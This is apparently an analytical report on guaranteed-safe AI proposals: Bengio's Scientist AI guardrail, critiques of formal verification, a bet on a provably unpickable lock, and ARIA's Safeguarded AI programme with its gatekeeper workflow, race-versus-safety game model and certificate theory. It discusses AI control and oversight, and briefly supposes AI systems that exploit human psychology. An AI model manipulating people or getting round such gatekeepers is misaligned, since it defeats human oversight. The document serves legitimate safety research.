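The grades measure strength, though, not time, and moving a world model from level 3 to level 4 could easily take longer than all the earlier steps together. A level 9 verifier also doesn't make up for a level 1 world model, since the proof is only about the model. If every partial result counts, it is hard to say when the plan is late. A provably secure login is useful, but it is poor evidence that anyone will be able to model an economy.

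### Scientist AI and its two horizons

In February 2025, Bengio, a co-author of the joint paper, led a further proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). It describes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. The AI's world model produces theories that could explain the observations, with a probability for each. An inference machine then uses the theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. Developers could use the system as a guardrail that estimates the chance that another AI's proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the chance is too high.

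In the short term, Bengio and colleagues propose fine-tuning an existing frontier model to generate hypotheses about what a user's request could lead to and to bound the worst cases. In the long term, they propose training a new system from scratch. They expect this to give much stronger guarantees, since the new system would not pick up the tendencies that current models get from imitating people and from reinforcement learning. They want to start work on both at once, and they concede that the weaker, short-term system might be the only one ready when the danger comes. They give no year for either.

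Their guarantee does not include a date either. The system's estimates should get closer to the correct probabilities with more computing power, but the hard guarantee holds only in the limit. Dalrymple and colleagues place a verifier of this kind at level 6 on their scale, two levels below the weakest that they count as strong. Anyone relying on the guardrail would want to know how wrong it might be today, and they cannot learn that from a guarantee of eventual convergence.

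### Faster proofs do not build the model

All three proposals count on AI to speed up the work. The main objection is that AI would not speed up the hardest parts. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, accepted that AI would probably help with proofs but thought the greatest difficulties come earlier, in writing rules that describe the world and in measuring its initial state.

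One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out design errors in its landing software, but they did not prove that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only a fifth of the risk, so even a perfect proof about the code would not address the other four-fifths.

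Biology is much harder. Dickson argued that predicting what a new virus will do to people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022 a leading research team simulated 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The model would also need initial data. Google researchers had mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, a millionth of the whole, and the map filled 1.4 petabytes. One of them thought a map of an entire brain was unlikely in the next few decades.

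Dickson did not expect AGI to speed up this modelling much. Human experts had already put millions of hours into such models, and he saw AGI as more experts of the same quality. He thought only superintelligence would help enough, and by then it would be too late. His claim about AGI is weaker than the rest of his argument. A million tireless new experts would make a great difference if modelling is slow because there are too few experts, but less if the delay comes from experiments and measurements, as in the brain map.

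Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, had turned down an offer to co-author the joint paper. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he was blunter than Dickson and said that proving synthesised DNA safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". That is a figure of speech, not a forecast, but his reason was that biologists still don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. He also thought that a world model only moves the problem, because its developer then has to show that it matches reality.

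DNA synthesis shows which part of the work AI can speed up. Dalrymple and colleagues describe two versions of the task. The modest one is a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This mostly requires comparing sequences with a list, and a better prover would help. In the ambitious version, the system has to show that the risk from any given sequence is below a set bound. A better prover would help little with that until biologists can say what makes a sequence harmful.

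Omohundro replied to Dickson that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify, so they don't have to verify whatever they find in the world. He added that physicists already know the laws behind everyday phenomena, and that engineers have built formal models on top of those laws. Someone else in the discussion objected that each of those models applies only in a limited domain. Engineers use different approximations for optical fibres and for friction, and they fill the gaps with measurements. Nobody could use quantum theory alone to work out in detail how water freezes under pressure. If that is right, each new field needs its own modelling work, however good the prover is.

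In another reply, Martinez Suñe pointed out that the approach does not require the zero failure rate that Dickson had assumed. But as the grid example showed, keeping the risk small still requires a very accurate model.

Another commenter showed that the difficulty does not depend on physics. It is feasible to prove that a program does what its designer wants, but far harder to prove that it will never set off an unknown bug in somebody else's database through a series of innocent-looking requests. That second proof would have to cover every way the rest of the internet can break.

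The main published answer to Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds is Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, from early 2025. She saw the approach as meant for AI systems that may no longer be safe to talk to because they could model and exploit human psychology. Its timing therefore depends on AI capabilities rather than a date. One critic asked in the comments how anybody would write a sound model of human psychology, or a specification that rules out exploiting it. Another commenter thought most of the proposals needed AI so capable that the plan would be irrelevant by the time it worked, which made them of little use if powerful AI was close. The exception was software security, where the commenter thought AI could already help.

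A supporter objected that, as far as they knew, no researcher in the field had promised significant projects for 2024. Several had planned to do conceptual work until AI tools improved. That may be true of 2024, but Dalrymple's roadmap had scheduled a series of projects for 2023.

In these exchanges, only a commenter on Goldhaber and Omohundro's post estimated how long the full programme would take. The commenter was fairly confident that it would take at least a "5-10-year Manhattan project", even with powerful AI assistance. Counting from August 2024, that means 2029 at the earliest. Omohundro answered that AI would do most of the work. The commenter agreed, and said the real worry was getting programmers to change their habits and replacing physical infrastructure. Omohundro thought programmers would only have to ask an AI for verified code, but suspected that big changes would not start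 until AI had caused disasters. People might therefore take years to install the model and proof after both were finished.

### A bet on a lock

One project that Goldhaber and Omohundro suggested was a mechanical lock that provably nobody can pick. Hatfield-Dodds called it "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and offered to bet that, by a set deadline, either nobody would have attempted it or the attempt would have failed. Goldhaber accepted, staking $1,000 against $10,000.

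They agreed on these terms:

- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if there is no formally verified design for a mechanical lock, if the verification does not show that the lock resists mechanical picking, or if fewer than three consistent copies exist.
- If the locks do exist, Goldhaber wins at the end of 2027 provided that experts have made credible attempts to pick one and failed. Hatfield-Dodds wins if an attempt succeeds.
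- If it is unclear whether anyone produced the locks, or if nobody makes a credible attempt, each gives half of their stake to charity.
- The design must allow at least a thousand different unpickable keys, and the pickers may study it in advance.

A member of the LessWrong team agreed to make sure that any dispute gets settled, probably by a majority vote of the team.

A lock is a good test because it is small and physical. The proof needs a model of the metal parts and of everything a burglar might do with them, and picking immediately proved hard to define. One commenter asked whether a key-shaped gadget with pressure sensors and adjustable cuts would count as a pick. Omohundro responded by proposing a different lock design. In ordinary locks, the same parts read the key and check it, so a picker can feel when a guess is right. If physically separate parts do these two jobs, the part a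 picker can reach contains no information about the correct key.

At those stakes, Goldhaber needed at least a one in eleven chance of winning, about 9 per cent, to break even. He later wrote that his estimate had fallen below 10 per cent, because he had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months and none had. He did not concede, because he was unsure how much AI might achieve on its own. The first deadline is now less than four weeks away. If Hatfield-Dodds wins because there is no lock, that will be weak evidence that such a lock is hard to make, since Goldhaber's reason for doubt was that nobody had started trying to make one.

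## ARIA's 2024 thesis and its limit of fifteen years

ARIA's programme had a budget and an end date, which the other proposals for guaranteed-safe AI lacked. Dalrymple published the first version of the programme thesis in February 2024, and ARIA announced the plan on 11 April, according to The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024). ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) gives the budget as £59 million over four years.

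Other sources gave different figures. *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture*, a forum post from the month the thesis appeared, mentions grants of £10 million to £50 million over three years. C2D3's *Funding call* (2024), a notice from a data-science centre at the University of Cambridge, gives the length as three to five years. Four years from the launch would have been the spring of 2028, a few months after the programme's present end date.

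The thesis makes a modest claim about what the programme would demonstrate before its funding ran out, and a much larger one about how long the world's AI developers could hold back while somebody finished the work.

### A demonstration in one narrow field

Dalrymple aimed to end the programme with "a compelling proof-of-concept demonstration, in at least one narrow domain". An AI system would either advise human operators or control operations directly, and it would have to beat existing operations on both performance and robustness. Full deployment in that domain also had to be worth billions of pounds. His examples were balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, optimising clinical trials and allocating radio channels in 5G networks. ARIA noted that balancing Britain's grid cost £7 billion in 2022/3, so a 1 per cent saving would be worth £70 million a year.

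The demonstration would use a workflow that Dalrymple called a gatekeeper, which lets an autonomous system operate only if its safety proof has been verified. Engineers would start from a frontier AI model, one of the most capable available, and adapt copies of it to different jobs. Some copies would help experts write the world model and the safety specification, and another would search for proofs. A further copy would become the controller, after training designed to make proofs about it easier to find.

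In Dalrymple's workflow diagram, the AI copies that write models are limited to roughly human ability, while the proof searcher and the controller may be strongly superhuman. This makes sense because people have to audit the models, whereas a small verified program checks the proofs.

He set each area of the programme against a claim that sceptics make:

| Area | Sceptics' claim | Planned demonstration |
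|---|---|---|
| Tooling | Nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world | A tool with which experts who are not mathematicians can model their own systems, and connect a model of an epidemic, say, to one of the power grid |
| Machine learning | An AI system that provably meets such a specification could not compete economically | A trained controller with verified safety bounds that outperforms uncertified ones, in simulation |
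| Applications | Nobody would use such systems even if they existed | An organisation that keeps one running in production |

Dalrymple thought that any one of these demonstrations would make the programme valuable, and that all three together would reveal "a viable and scalable path to safe transformative AI". The standards for the three are quite different. A controller that beat current grid software in a simulator would meet the machine-learning goal and arguably the headline promise of a proof of concept, but it would meet the applications goal only if a grid company were using it.

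The choice of field also limits how much a success would prove. Dalrymple wanted fields in which scientists already agree on how things work, measurements are good, small errors in the starting data do not ruin the predictions, and an existing method provides a comparison. Ideally the only difficulty would be that "there's just a lot of moving parts". These conditions are sensible for a four-year project, but a demonstration in a field chosen because it is easy to model would not answer Dickson's objection that writing the world model is the slow part.

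### Theory first, applications second

Dalrymple planned to fund the work in this order:

1. The theory of a common language for world models, specifications and proofs.
2. Small awards to find out what users in particular industries need.
3. The machine-learning work, in a single institution.
4. Software that implements the theory.
5. Interfaces for the people who write and audit the models.

In the original plan, the applications came last. Readers of the first draft told Dalrymple to find out early whether the tools would be useful to anybody, so he moved the applications to second place.

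The first call for proposals opened with the launch and offered up to £3.5 million for theory. In it, Dalrymple explained that he was starting with theory because most of the thesis depended on whether that work made progress. Testing the riskiest assumption first is reasonable, especially when mathematicians cost much less than a machine-learning laboratory. Reviewers of the 2023 roadmap had instead wanted small working prototypes that might expose a fatal problem in any part of the plan. Starting the applications work earlier partly met that request, but the early teams would be drafting their models by hand, without the tools.

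The parts also depended on one another. The software team needed the theory, and the machine-learning team had to train models to be fluent in a language that did not exist yet. The applications teams needed both the software and the models. Four years would probably be too short for each team to wait for the one before it, so the teams would have to start with provisional versions of each other's work. Dalrymple said he was "still trying to figure out" the shortest route to getting each area started. ARIA had therefore announced the programme's length before its director knew how the parts would fit into that time.

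### What would have to be finished in fifteen years

Even complete success would leave most of the work undone. In the theory call, Dalrymple described the most ambitious goal as a combined model of every process critical to protecting humanity from catastrophe. A worldwide network of "safeguarding" AI systems would use this model to ensure that no AI system, including any in the network, took actions with an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. The network would also work against pandemics and climate change.

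Dalrymple hoped the programme would help create a scientific consensus that such a defence was feasible and could be ready in under 15 years, and that AI with safety guarantees would in the meantime deliver more than 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI. He argued that if developers and governments believed all this, they could agree to follow the safe path out of self-interest. After that, it would be safe to release the full potential of superhuman AI.

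The argument uses a condition from his 2022 plan, that members must be better off for joining the coalition. The thesis adds a mathematical model of when they would be.

### Two players and one delay

The model, in an appendix to the thesis, has two players, which could be companies or countries. Each chooses between safe development and mainstream development, which comes without guarantees. Dalrymple scores the outcomes from 0, for an AI accident that ruins everything for both players, to 1, for winning the race with mainstream AI that turns out well.

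He assumes the following:

- Mainstream AI leads to an accident with a probability of 50 per cent, and safe AI with a probability of 0.6 per cent.
- If both players make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning the race. A player who chooses safety alone wins only 5 per cent of the time.
- A player who loses to mainstream AI keeps 10 per cent of the winner's value, provided there is no accident. A player who loses to safe AI keeps at least 99 per cent, because its developers would design it to serve many parties.

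In Dalrymple's model, the drawback of safe AI is delay. For the first T years it delivers only a fraction α0 of the benefits mainstream AI would deliver, and after that it delivers all of them. Dalrymple weighs early benefits against later ones with a discount factor γ = 1/1.0533, so a benefit that arrives a year later counts for about 5 per cent less. He took the figure from the US central bank's interest rate at the time.

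With this discounting, the first T years hold a share 1 − γᵀ of the total value of the future, and all later years hold the remaining γᵀ. Safe AI earns α0 of the early share and the whole of the late share. Its value relative to mainstream AI is therefore

α = α0(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ

In Dalrymple's worked example, the safe path takes ten years and delivers 16.9 per cent of mainstream value in the meantime. The first ten years account for about 40.5 per cent of the total value, and all later years account for the other 59.5 per cent. So α = 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595, or about 0.66. For an investor who discounts future value, a ten-year delay therefore loses roughly a third of the value of the future.

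The four payoffs follow, taking the loser's share under safe AI as exactly 99 per cent:

- If both players choose safety, each gets 0.66, less a little for the small accident risk and the loser's slightly smaller share. The result still rounds to 0.66.
- A player who races while the other chooses safety wins 95 per cent of the time and avoids an accident in half of those cases, which is worth 0.475. In the other 5 per cent the safe player wins, which adds about 0.03. The total is 0.51.
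- A player who chooses safety while the other races gets 0.05 × 0.66 from the rare wins and 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.1 from the losses that do not end in an accident. This comes to 0.08.
- If both race, each has a one in four chance of winning without an accident and a one in four chance of losing without one. That gives 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.28.

| A player's own choice | If the other chooses safety | If the other chooses mainstream |
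|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

If both players have chosen safety, a player who switches to racing goes from 0.66 to 0.51, so neither wants to switch. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing alone. If both are racing, a player who switches to safety goes from 0.28 to 0.08, so mutual racing is also an equilibrium, even though it leaves both players much worse off than mutual safety.

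Game theorists call this pattern a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, and either can catch a hare alone, but a hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases hares catches nothing. Dalrymple was right that the safe path could create a new equilibrium, but the old one would still exist, and the world may already be in it.

With these payoffs, a player does better by choosing safety only if it thinks the other is more than about 57 per cent likely to do the same. (This figure and any below that are not attributed to Dalrymple are new calculations from his formulas and should be rechecked before anyone relies on them.) The threshold is higher with more rivals. If a company has four competitors who decide independently, and one defector is enough to start the race, each of the four must be about 87 per cent likely to choose safety.

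With the other inputs unchanged, racing would stop being stable only if the accident risk of mainstream AI exceeded about 93 per cent, or if the only player to choose safety had at least about a 37 per cent chance of winning, rather than 5 per cent.

### How long is too long?

Mutual safety stays stable as long as a player who breaks away cannot expect to gain. If q is the probability that mainstream AI leads to an accident, the condition works out as

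α ≥ 1.01 × (1 − q)

The share of value that safe AI keeps, α, must be at least about as large as q, the chance that mainstream AI turns out well. If q is 50 per cent, α must be at least 0.505. Each extra year of delay lowers α, and T reaches its limit when α falls to 0.505.

This happens after about 17 years if safe AI delivers 16.9 per cent of mainstream value, and after about 14 years if it delivers 5 per cent. Dalrymple's "under 15 years" and "over 5 per cent" are round numbers that together slightly overstate what the model allows, because a wait of exactly 15 years would require safe AI to deliver about 8.6 per cent.

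The 5 per cent makes little difference. In this model, mutual safety would remain stable for about 13 years even if safe AI delivered nothing until it was finished, and early economic value adds only another year. That value may still be important for keeping companies solvent or voters patient.

The accident risk matters far more. The table shows the longest delay, in years, at which mutual safety remains stable:

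| Accident risk of mainstream AI | Safe AI delivers 5% in the meantime | Safe AI delivers 16.9% | 16.9%, and rivals detect and match any defection at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14 | 17 | 39 |
| 35% | 9 | 10 | 28 |
| 20% | 4 | 5 | 21 |
| 10% | 2 | 2 | 18 |

If the players believe the risk is 20 per cent, a ten-year wait is far too long. Racing against a safe opponent would be worth 0.79, compared with 0.66 for staying safe. The players would face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both prefer mutual safety to mutual racing, worth 0.44 each, but each has a reason to break the agreement. A ten-year wait is stable at 16.9 per cent only if the players put the accident risk of mainstream AI at about 34 per cent or more.

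Dalrymple calls his figure of 50 per cent "minimally confident", and it does not come from evidence about AI. If someone knows nothing about the probabilities of two possible outcomes, a guess of one half can be wrong by at most one half, while any other guess could be further off. That is a reasonable way to choose a number without evidence, but governments and AI companies think they know something about the probabilities. Whether they would wait ten years depends on their own estimates, and an optimistic company would want to defect even if it accepted every other number in the model.

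The limit of 17 years also depends on the interest rate, which Dalrymple chose to represent the preferences of large investors. At 10 per cent, a rate that a company backed by impatient investors might use, the limit is about nine and a half years. At 1 per cent, the rate he uses for the distant future in another chart, it is about 90 years. A government that cares about people born in 2100 would accept a much longer wait than the fifteen years in the thesis.

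The last column of the table shows the effect of detection. The model assumes that both players choose only once, but in reality a player who saw a rival break away could start racing too. If this happened immediately, the defector would get the payoff for mutual racing and could not exploit the other's restraint. With a 20 per cent accident risk, the limit would then rise from about 5 years to about 21, so detecting defection would help the agreement more than finishing the research a few years sooner.

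Dalrymple had something like this in mind for the tooling area. He wanted its software to be open source partly because rivals could build on it to check the proof certificates of one another's AI. These checks would show that a declared system meets the agreed rules, but they would have to be combined with some means of finding hidden data centres, where a country could run an undeclared system.

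### From thirty years to thirteen

Dalrymple marked three points on a chart in the thesis, which a later accessible version describes in words. The first is the "current perception", in which guaranteed-safe AI needs 30 years of research and delivers 3 per cent of mainstream value. At that point α is about 0.23, so mutual safety is worth less to the players than mutual racing, at 0.28, and they would refuse the safe path even if they fully trusted each other.

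The other two points assume that the programme succeeds. People would then believe that the safe path needs 13 years and delivers 6 per cent, whereas in reality it would need 10 years and deliver 20 per cent on the chart or 16.9 per cent in the appendix. An arrow labelled "Opportunity" runs from the current perception to the later one. The programme's strategic purpose was therefore to lower people's estimate of the remaining work from 30 years to 13 by giving them a convincing example.

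At 13 years and 6 per cent, mutual safety is only just stable. A player who broke away would lose about 0.03, compared with 0.15 in the ten-year case, and each player would need to be about 87 per cent sure that the other would keep to it. A small change in the estimated accident risk would be enough to make it unstable. The programme would have had to persuade people of more than the minimum before an agreement was likely to last.

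The programme also did not aim to change beliefs about the accident risk. The risk stays at 50 per cent in both movements on the chart, one along the axis for years and the other along the axis for economic value. A grid controller with a safety proof might convince a minister that guaranteed-safe AI is practical, but it would give the minister no new reason to think that mainstream AI is dangerous.

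### A wait that players would accept

The fifteen years are the longest wait the players would tolerate, not a forecast of when the work will be finished. The ten years come closer to a forecast, because Dalrymple calls them the "reality after a successful programme". But he uses the figure as an input, doesn't break down the work that would take ten years, and attaches no calendar date to it. If the programme had succeeded in 2028, as ARIA's original four years implied, and every important developer had committed to the safe path immediately, the ten years would have ended in 2038 and the fifteen in 2043. Each year of negotiation would make both dates a year later.

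Dalrymple gave a looser estimate in the revised thesis of August 2024. He compared ARIA with the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body whose work directly informs policy, and wrote that ARIA's research had the potential to open up new approaches to safety and governance in "3-10 years". Such approaches could be anything from a useful tool to an international agreement, so the estimate does not help predict when the worldwide network would exist.

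The model also leaves out the possibility that the research fails. This is a serious omission, because the players would be giving up a third of the future's discounted value for something that might not work. Suppose that after ten years the safe path turned out to be impossible and both players started to race. They would have gained a little value in the meantime and would then face the usual accident risk, so the whole course would be worth only about 0.23. Mutual safety would be stable only if each player thought the research was at least 65 per cent likely to succeed.

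Dalrymple's earlier estimate of about 30 per cent for the open agency architecture is not strictly comparable, because it also included meeting the deadline. Still, players who shared his doubts about the 2022 plan would probably not agree to wait ten years for it. They might agree to a shorter first stage and decide after two or three years whether to continue, but the model does not include that option.

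### If superhuman AI researchers arrive in 2027

The waiting period would have to begin before anyone won the race, which some forecasters now expect to happen very soon. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, gives the latest forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress. All the forecasters think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as the point where an AI company would do better with only automated researchers than with only the best human ones. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

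Lifland and colleagues' main new evidence was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past. They calculated from METR's figures that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a large effect by November. They then tried several simple extrapolations, most of which put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

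Forecasts that change this quickly deserve some caution. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median date for a lesser milestone, the automation of coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported almost no change, but three months later the forecasts changed a great deal. Dalrymple's schedule looks little better under the older forecasts, though. Before the November update, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, gave even odds of a superhuman researcher before 2029, about a decade earlier than 2038.

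This is all consistent with the fifteen-year limit. The November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down by much, while the limit is how long developers might agree to slow down. The forecasts affect the date by which developers would have to agree. In the model, a player who chooses mainstream development starts to receive its full value at once, so players face the choice when very powerful AI is within reach. If that happens in 2027, they will have to choose before or just as ARIA's programme ends. If their beliefs about guaranteed-safe AI are still close to Dalrymple's "current perception" of 30 years and 3 per cent, the model predicts that they will race.

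Faster AI could also shorten the wait. If automated researchers cut the ten years to six, mutual safety would be stable at an accident risk of about 23 per cent, instead of 34. But METR's estimate concerns progress in AI, and the development of world models that depend on slow measurements may speed up much less.

Beliefs about the accident risk could change too. Lifland and colleagues think that companies are not on track to make a superhuman researcher reliably pursue the goals they intend. They call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. Anyone who shares their view is likely to accept a long wait. But a pause in 2027 would begin before the kind of demonstration that Dalrymple had counted on to persuade people that waiting was worthwhile.

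## The tooling area: theory, software and interfaces

ARIA's programme needed new tools before it could demonstrate anything. In 2024, an engineer who wanted a certified grid controller had no single language for describing the grid, the limit on blackouts and the proof that the controller keeps blackouts within that limit. There was also no software that could store all three and check them against one another. The tooling area had to supply the language and the software, along with interfaces for experts who are not mathematicians and fair procedures for deciding how much risk is acceptable.

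The order mattered because the software teams would implement the language that the theory teams defined, and the interface teams would build on that software. The governance teams could start on their own, but their work would eventually have to fit into the same tools.

### One language for frequencies, faults and repair crews

In the April 2024 theory call, Dalrymple listed the kinds of model the language should be able to express. He wanted so many because a single system, such as a power grid, can need several. The grid's frequency follows a differential equation. A transformer that fails at random is a Markov process, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present one. The backlog of repairs suits a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move from place to place as jobs start and finish. Each kind of model has its own specialists, who often don't know the others' methods,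 and Dalrymple saw this fragmentation as part of the problem.

He also wanted the language to join models in three ways:

- A system can switch between modes, as when a storm splits the grid into separate islands.
- Two systems can run side by side and agree at a boundary, as the grid and the gas network do at a gas-fired power station.
- One system can set the inputs of another, as when a weather model drives the demand for heating.

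Modellers have to simplify models as well as join them. A wire-by-wire model of one town is too big to include in a national model, so an engineer would replace it with a cruder model that allows every behaviour the detailed one allows, and perhaps more. A controller that is provably safe with the crude model is then safe with the detailed one too. Dalrymple wanted the language to let modellers state and verify that a replacement is valid in this sense.

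Version control had to extend to the proofs. If the grid's owner replaces one transformer, the resulting small change to the model should require only a small change to the certificate. The language also had to represent a neural network with 100 million parameters without treating it as a black box, because a proof about a network usually depends on its internal structure.

Dalrymple thought that, in the best case, the result could be as influential as the relational model, the way of organising data in tables that Edgar Codd proposed in 1970 and that led to the database language SQL. The relational model was slow to reach the market, though, and the first commercial SQL database came out nine years after Codd's paper.

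### The calls and the awards

ARIA held separate competitions for the parts of the area:

| Part | Call opened | Money on offer | Teams expected | Planned period | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory, first phase | 11 April 2024 | Up to £3.5m | 10–16 | Until September 2025 | 22 projects |
| Governance, first phase | 15 October 2024 | £3.4m | 2–6 | March 2025 to September 2026 | 6 teams |
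| Software and interfaces | 11 February 2025 | £14.2m | 3–6 | From June 2025, to September 2027 for software and December 2027 for interfaces | HASH among the teams |
| Theory, second phase | Planned for March 2025 | About £1.9m | Not stated | September 2025 to September 2026 | 15 projects active in August 2026 |
| Governance, second phase | Expected around late 2026 | £1m | Not stated | Late in the programme | No call listed in early December 2026 |

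The £3.5m for theory was a spending limit for the first year. If ARIA kept to it, the 22 projects received at most about £160,000 each on average. Dalrymple had expected to make no more than 16 awards, so he had more approaches to reconcile than planned.

Each applicant had to pick one problem that the eventual language would plausibly need to solve, but did not have to propose a complete solution. The criteria for success had to be precise enough for a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Dalrymple planned to let the teams explore in the first phase and bring them together around a single design in the second.

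He had also said that the software call would follow later in 2024. It opened in February 2025, with an April deadline and work planned to start in early June. A delay of a few weeks beyond the end of the year is weak evidence of how difficult the research was, but the software contracts show how closely the parts depended on one another. The first task Dalrymple gave the software teams was to draw up detailed requirements with the theory teams. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* explained that applicants did not have to submit a full technical design because that would mean satisfying "a set of requirements that doesn't exist yet".

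After 12 months, ARIA would decide whether each software team should continue, judging it mainly on how well it had worked out those requirements. On the original dates, the decision fell in June 2026 and the contracts ended in September 2027, which left the teams that passed about 15 months to develop the software. For the first three of those months, the theory teams would still be finishing the definition of the language the software had to implement.

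The interface teams had three months longer and an easier start. They also faced a decision after a year, but could spend that year designing and testing a small set of interfaces. ARIA would judge them by reviews from the programme's other teams, who were their first users.

### The definition that was due in September 2026

Dalrymple wanted all the theory projects to contribute to one document, a "dissertation-length definition" of the languages, which every other part of the programme could use as a reference. ARIA would choose one team as lead author when it reviewed the first phase, and that team would deliver the document in the second phase, originally scheduled to end in September 2026.

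The definition does not appear to be public. In May 2026 Ammann still described it as something the programme aimed to deliver. ARIA's *Funded projects*, a list of the programme's teams, still called it an "intended output" in September. That wording has not changed since ARIA first introduced the theory teams, so the page may be out of date. A draft may also be circulating inside the programme. On the public evidence, the definition is probably late, but ARIA has not dropped it. Ammann kept it as an aim and added another, a library of results about how models combine.

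By August 2026, ARIA listed 15 of the 22 theory projects as active and seven as closed, though a closed project may only have reached the end of a one-year grant. One of the seven was Vanessa Kosoy's, which included work on infra-Bayesianism, the theory that the 2023 roadmap had put at the centre of the world model. Ammann still wants the language to handle unknown as well as known probabilities, but she does not tie it to Kosoy's theory. She is betting on category theory, the mathematics of how structures relate and combine, because circuits, Petri nets and computer programs can all be drawn as diagrams of objects connected by rules.

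Alex Kavvos's project at the University of Bristol also changed its subject, from a logic for systems that change state, called two-dimensional Kripke semantics, to "event structures" as world models. Dalrymple had expected some such changes, because a team may discover only during the work that it has posed the wrong problem.

### Certified parts and a certified whole

The theory can contribute to a large system by establishing when combining separately certified components produces a certified whole, as Capucci and Myers (2026) did in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*.

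They start from a simple kind of machine. It has a state s, it displays an output v(s), and when it receives an input i it moves to a new state u(s, i). To certify it, an engineer chooses three conditions, each either true or false. Condition φ picks out the safe states, α the inputs that the component may assume it will receive, and γ the outputs that it guarantees. The certificate then consists of two implications:

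φ(s) and α(i) ⇒ φ(u(s, i))

φ(s) ⇒ γ(v(s))

An allowed input takes a safe state to another safe state, and the output from a safe state always satisfies the guarantee.

Suppose a transformer is certified to stay below its maximum temperature as long as it receives at most 50 megawatts, and a wind farm is certified to send it no more than 40. To certify the pair, the engineer only has to check that the wind farm's maximum is within the transformer's limit. If the owner later installs turbines that can send 60 megawatts, that check fails, which shows that the problem is at the connection. The transformer's certificate remains valid.

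This can save a lot of work. Ten components with 100 states each have 100¹⁰ combined states, or a hundred billion billion, which no computer can check one by one. The components have only a thousand states in total if checked separately, although the engineer must also check their possible inputs and the connections between them.

Grids contain loops, which seem to make the reasoning circular, since the wind farm may be safe only if the transformer works as guaranteed, and the transformer only if the wind farm does. The reasoning still holds because each machine's output depends on its present state and not on its present input. If both machines start in safe states, both outputs are within their guarantees. Both inputs are then within the assumptions, so both machines are in safe states at the next step, and the same argument applies again.

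Capucci and Myers also prove that if a detailed component behaves like a simpler one that already has a certificate, the detailed one inherits the certificate. Their framework therefore covers two items on Dalrymple's wish-list: joining models and replacing a detailed model with a cruder one.

They extend the method to systems that change continuously, using Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function gives each state a score, somewhat like a measure of energy, that falls as the system settles down. Outside disturbances can push the score up again. Suppose, for a component with score V and a disturbance of size d, that

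dV/dt ≤ −V + d²

If d never exceeds 2, the right-hand side is zero or negative whenever V is at least 4, so a score that starts at 4 or below can never rise above 4. The limit on the disturbance is the assumption, and the guarantee follows from the limit on the score. An engineer can pass such limits from one component to the next, as with the megawatts.

The result falls short of what the programme needs in two ways. First, in its basic form the certificate proves a true-or-false property, such as staying in a safe state, whereas the grid's owner wants a limit of one in 10,000 on the probability of a blackout. Second, Capucci and Myers concentrated on the abstract algebra and left practical implementations to future work, so somebody still has to turn the rules into software that an engineer can use.

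The paper is better evidence that the theory teams worked together. Capucci and Myers led separate ARIA projects, and in it they thank members of three others. Dalrymple had brought the teams together every quarter, hoping for collaborations like this.

### Proofs that something will happen

Mirco Giacobbe's team at the University of Birmingham works on the certificates themselves. The barrier certificate for the grid used a danger score that never rises on average (a supermartingale), which can show that a blackout is unlikely. The owner may also want to know that the power will come back after a blackout.

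That requires the score to fall. Suppose it can never go below zero, starts at 12 when the blackout begins, and drops by at least 0.5 an hour on average until the power returns. The expected length of the blackout is then at most 24 hours, because a longer expected length would mean an average drop of more than 12, which would take the score below zero.

ARIA says the project aims to develop a single theory of these certificates that extends all the existing ones. It would cover temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "always", "eventually" and "again and again". If the team succeeds, it will supply part of the programme's promised proof language, and the software teams will have one general kind of certificate to check instead of many specialised ones.

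### What people would see

HASH, a software company, is designing an interface called UHURA, after the translator in *Star Trek*. ARIA's *HASH* (2026) is an interview with the company's founder, Dei Vilkinsons, and its technical head, Ciaran Morinan. They also apply the programme's tools to drug supply chains.

Vilkinsons finds it hardest to choose how much detail to show. A supply chain that looks like ten steps on a chart may have fifty, with twenty branches and several rules for emergencies. A manager needs the ten steps, but an auditor may need all fifty, because a dangerous exception could be in any of them. Much of the relevant knowledge is not in any database, so an interface has to help people notice and state it. Morinan added that members of different teams could talk for some time before realising they meant different things by "model" or "specification".

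These problems affect the guarantee itself. If an expert misreads the interface and approves a world model that leaves out the emergency rules, the proof will be correct, but it will apply to a supply chain that differs from the real one.

Vilkinsons hoped the work would move from technical foundations to real applications over the following year. The interview came out in June 2026, when the 12-month decision was due, so HASH had presumably passed it.

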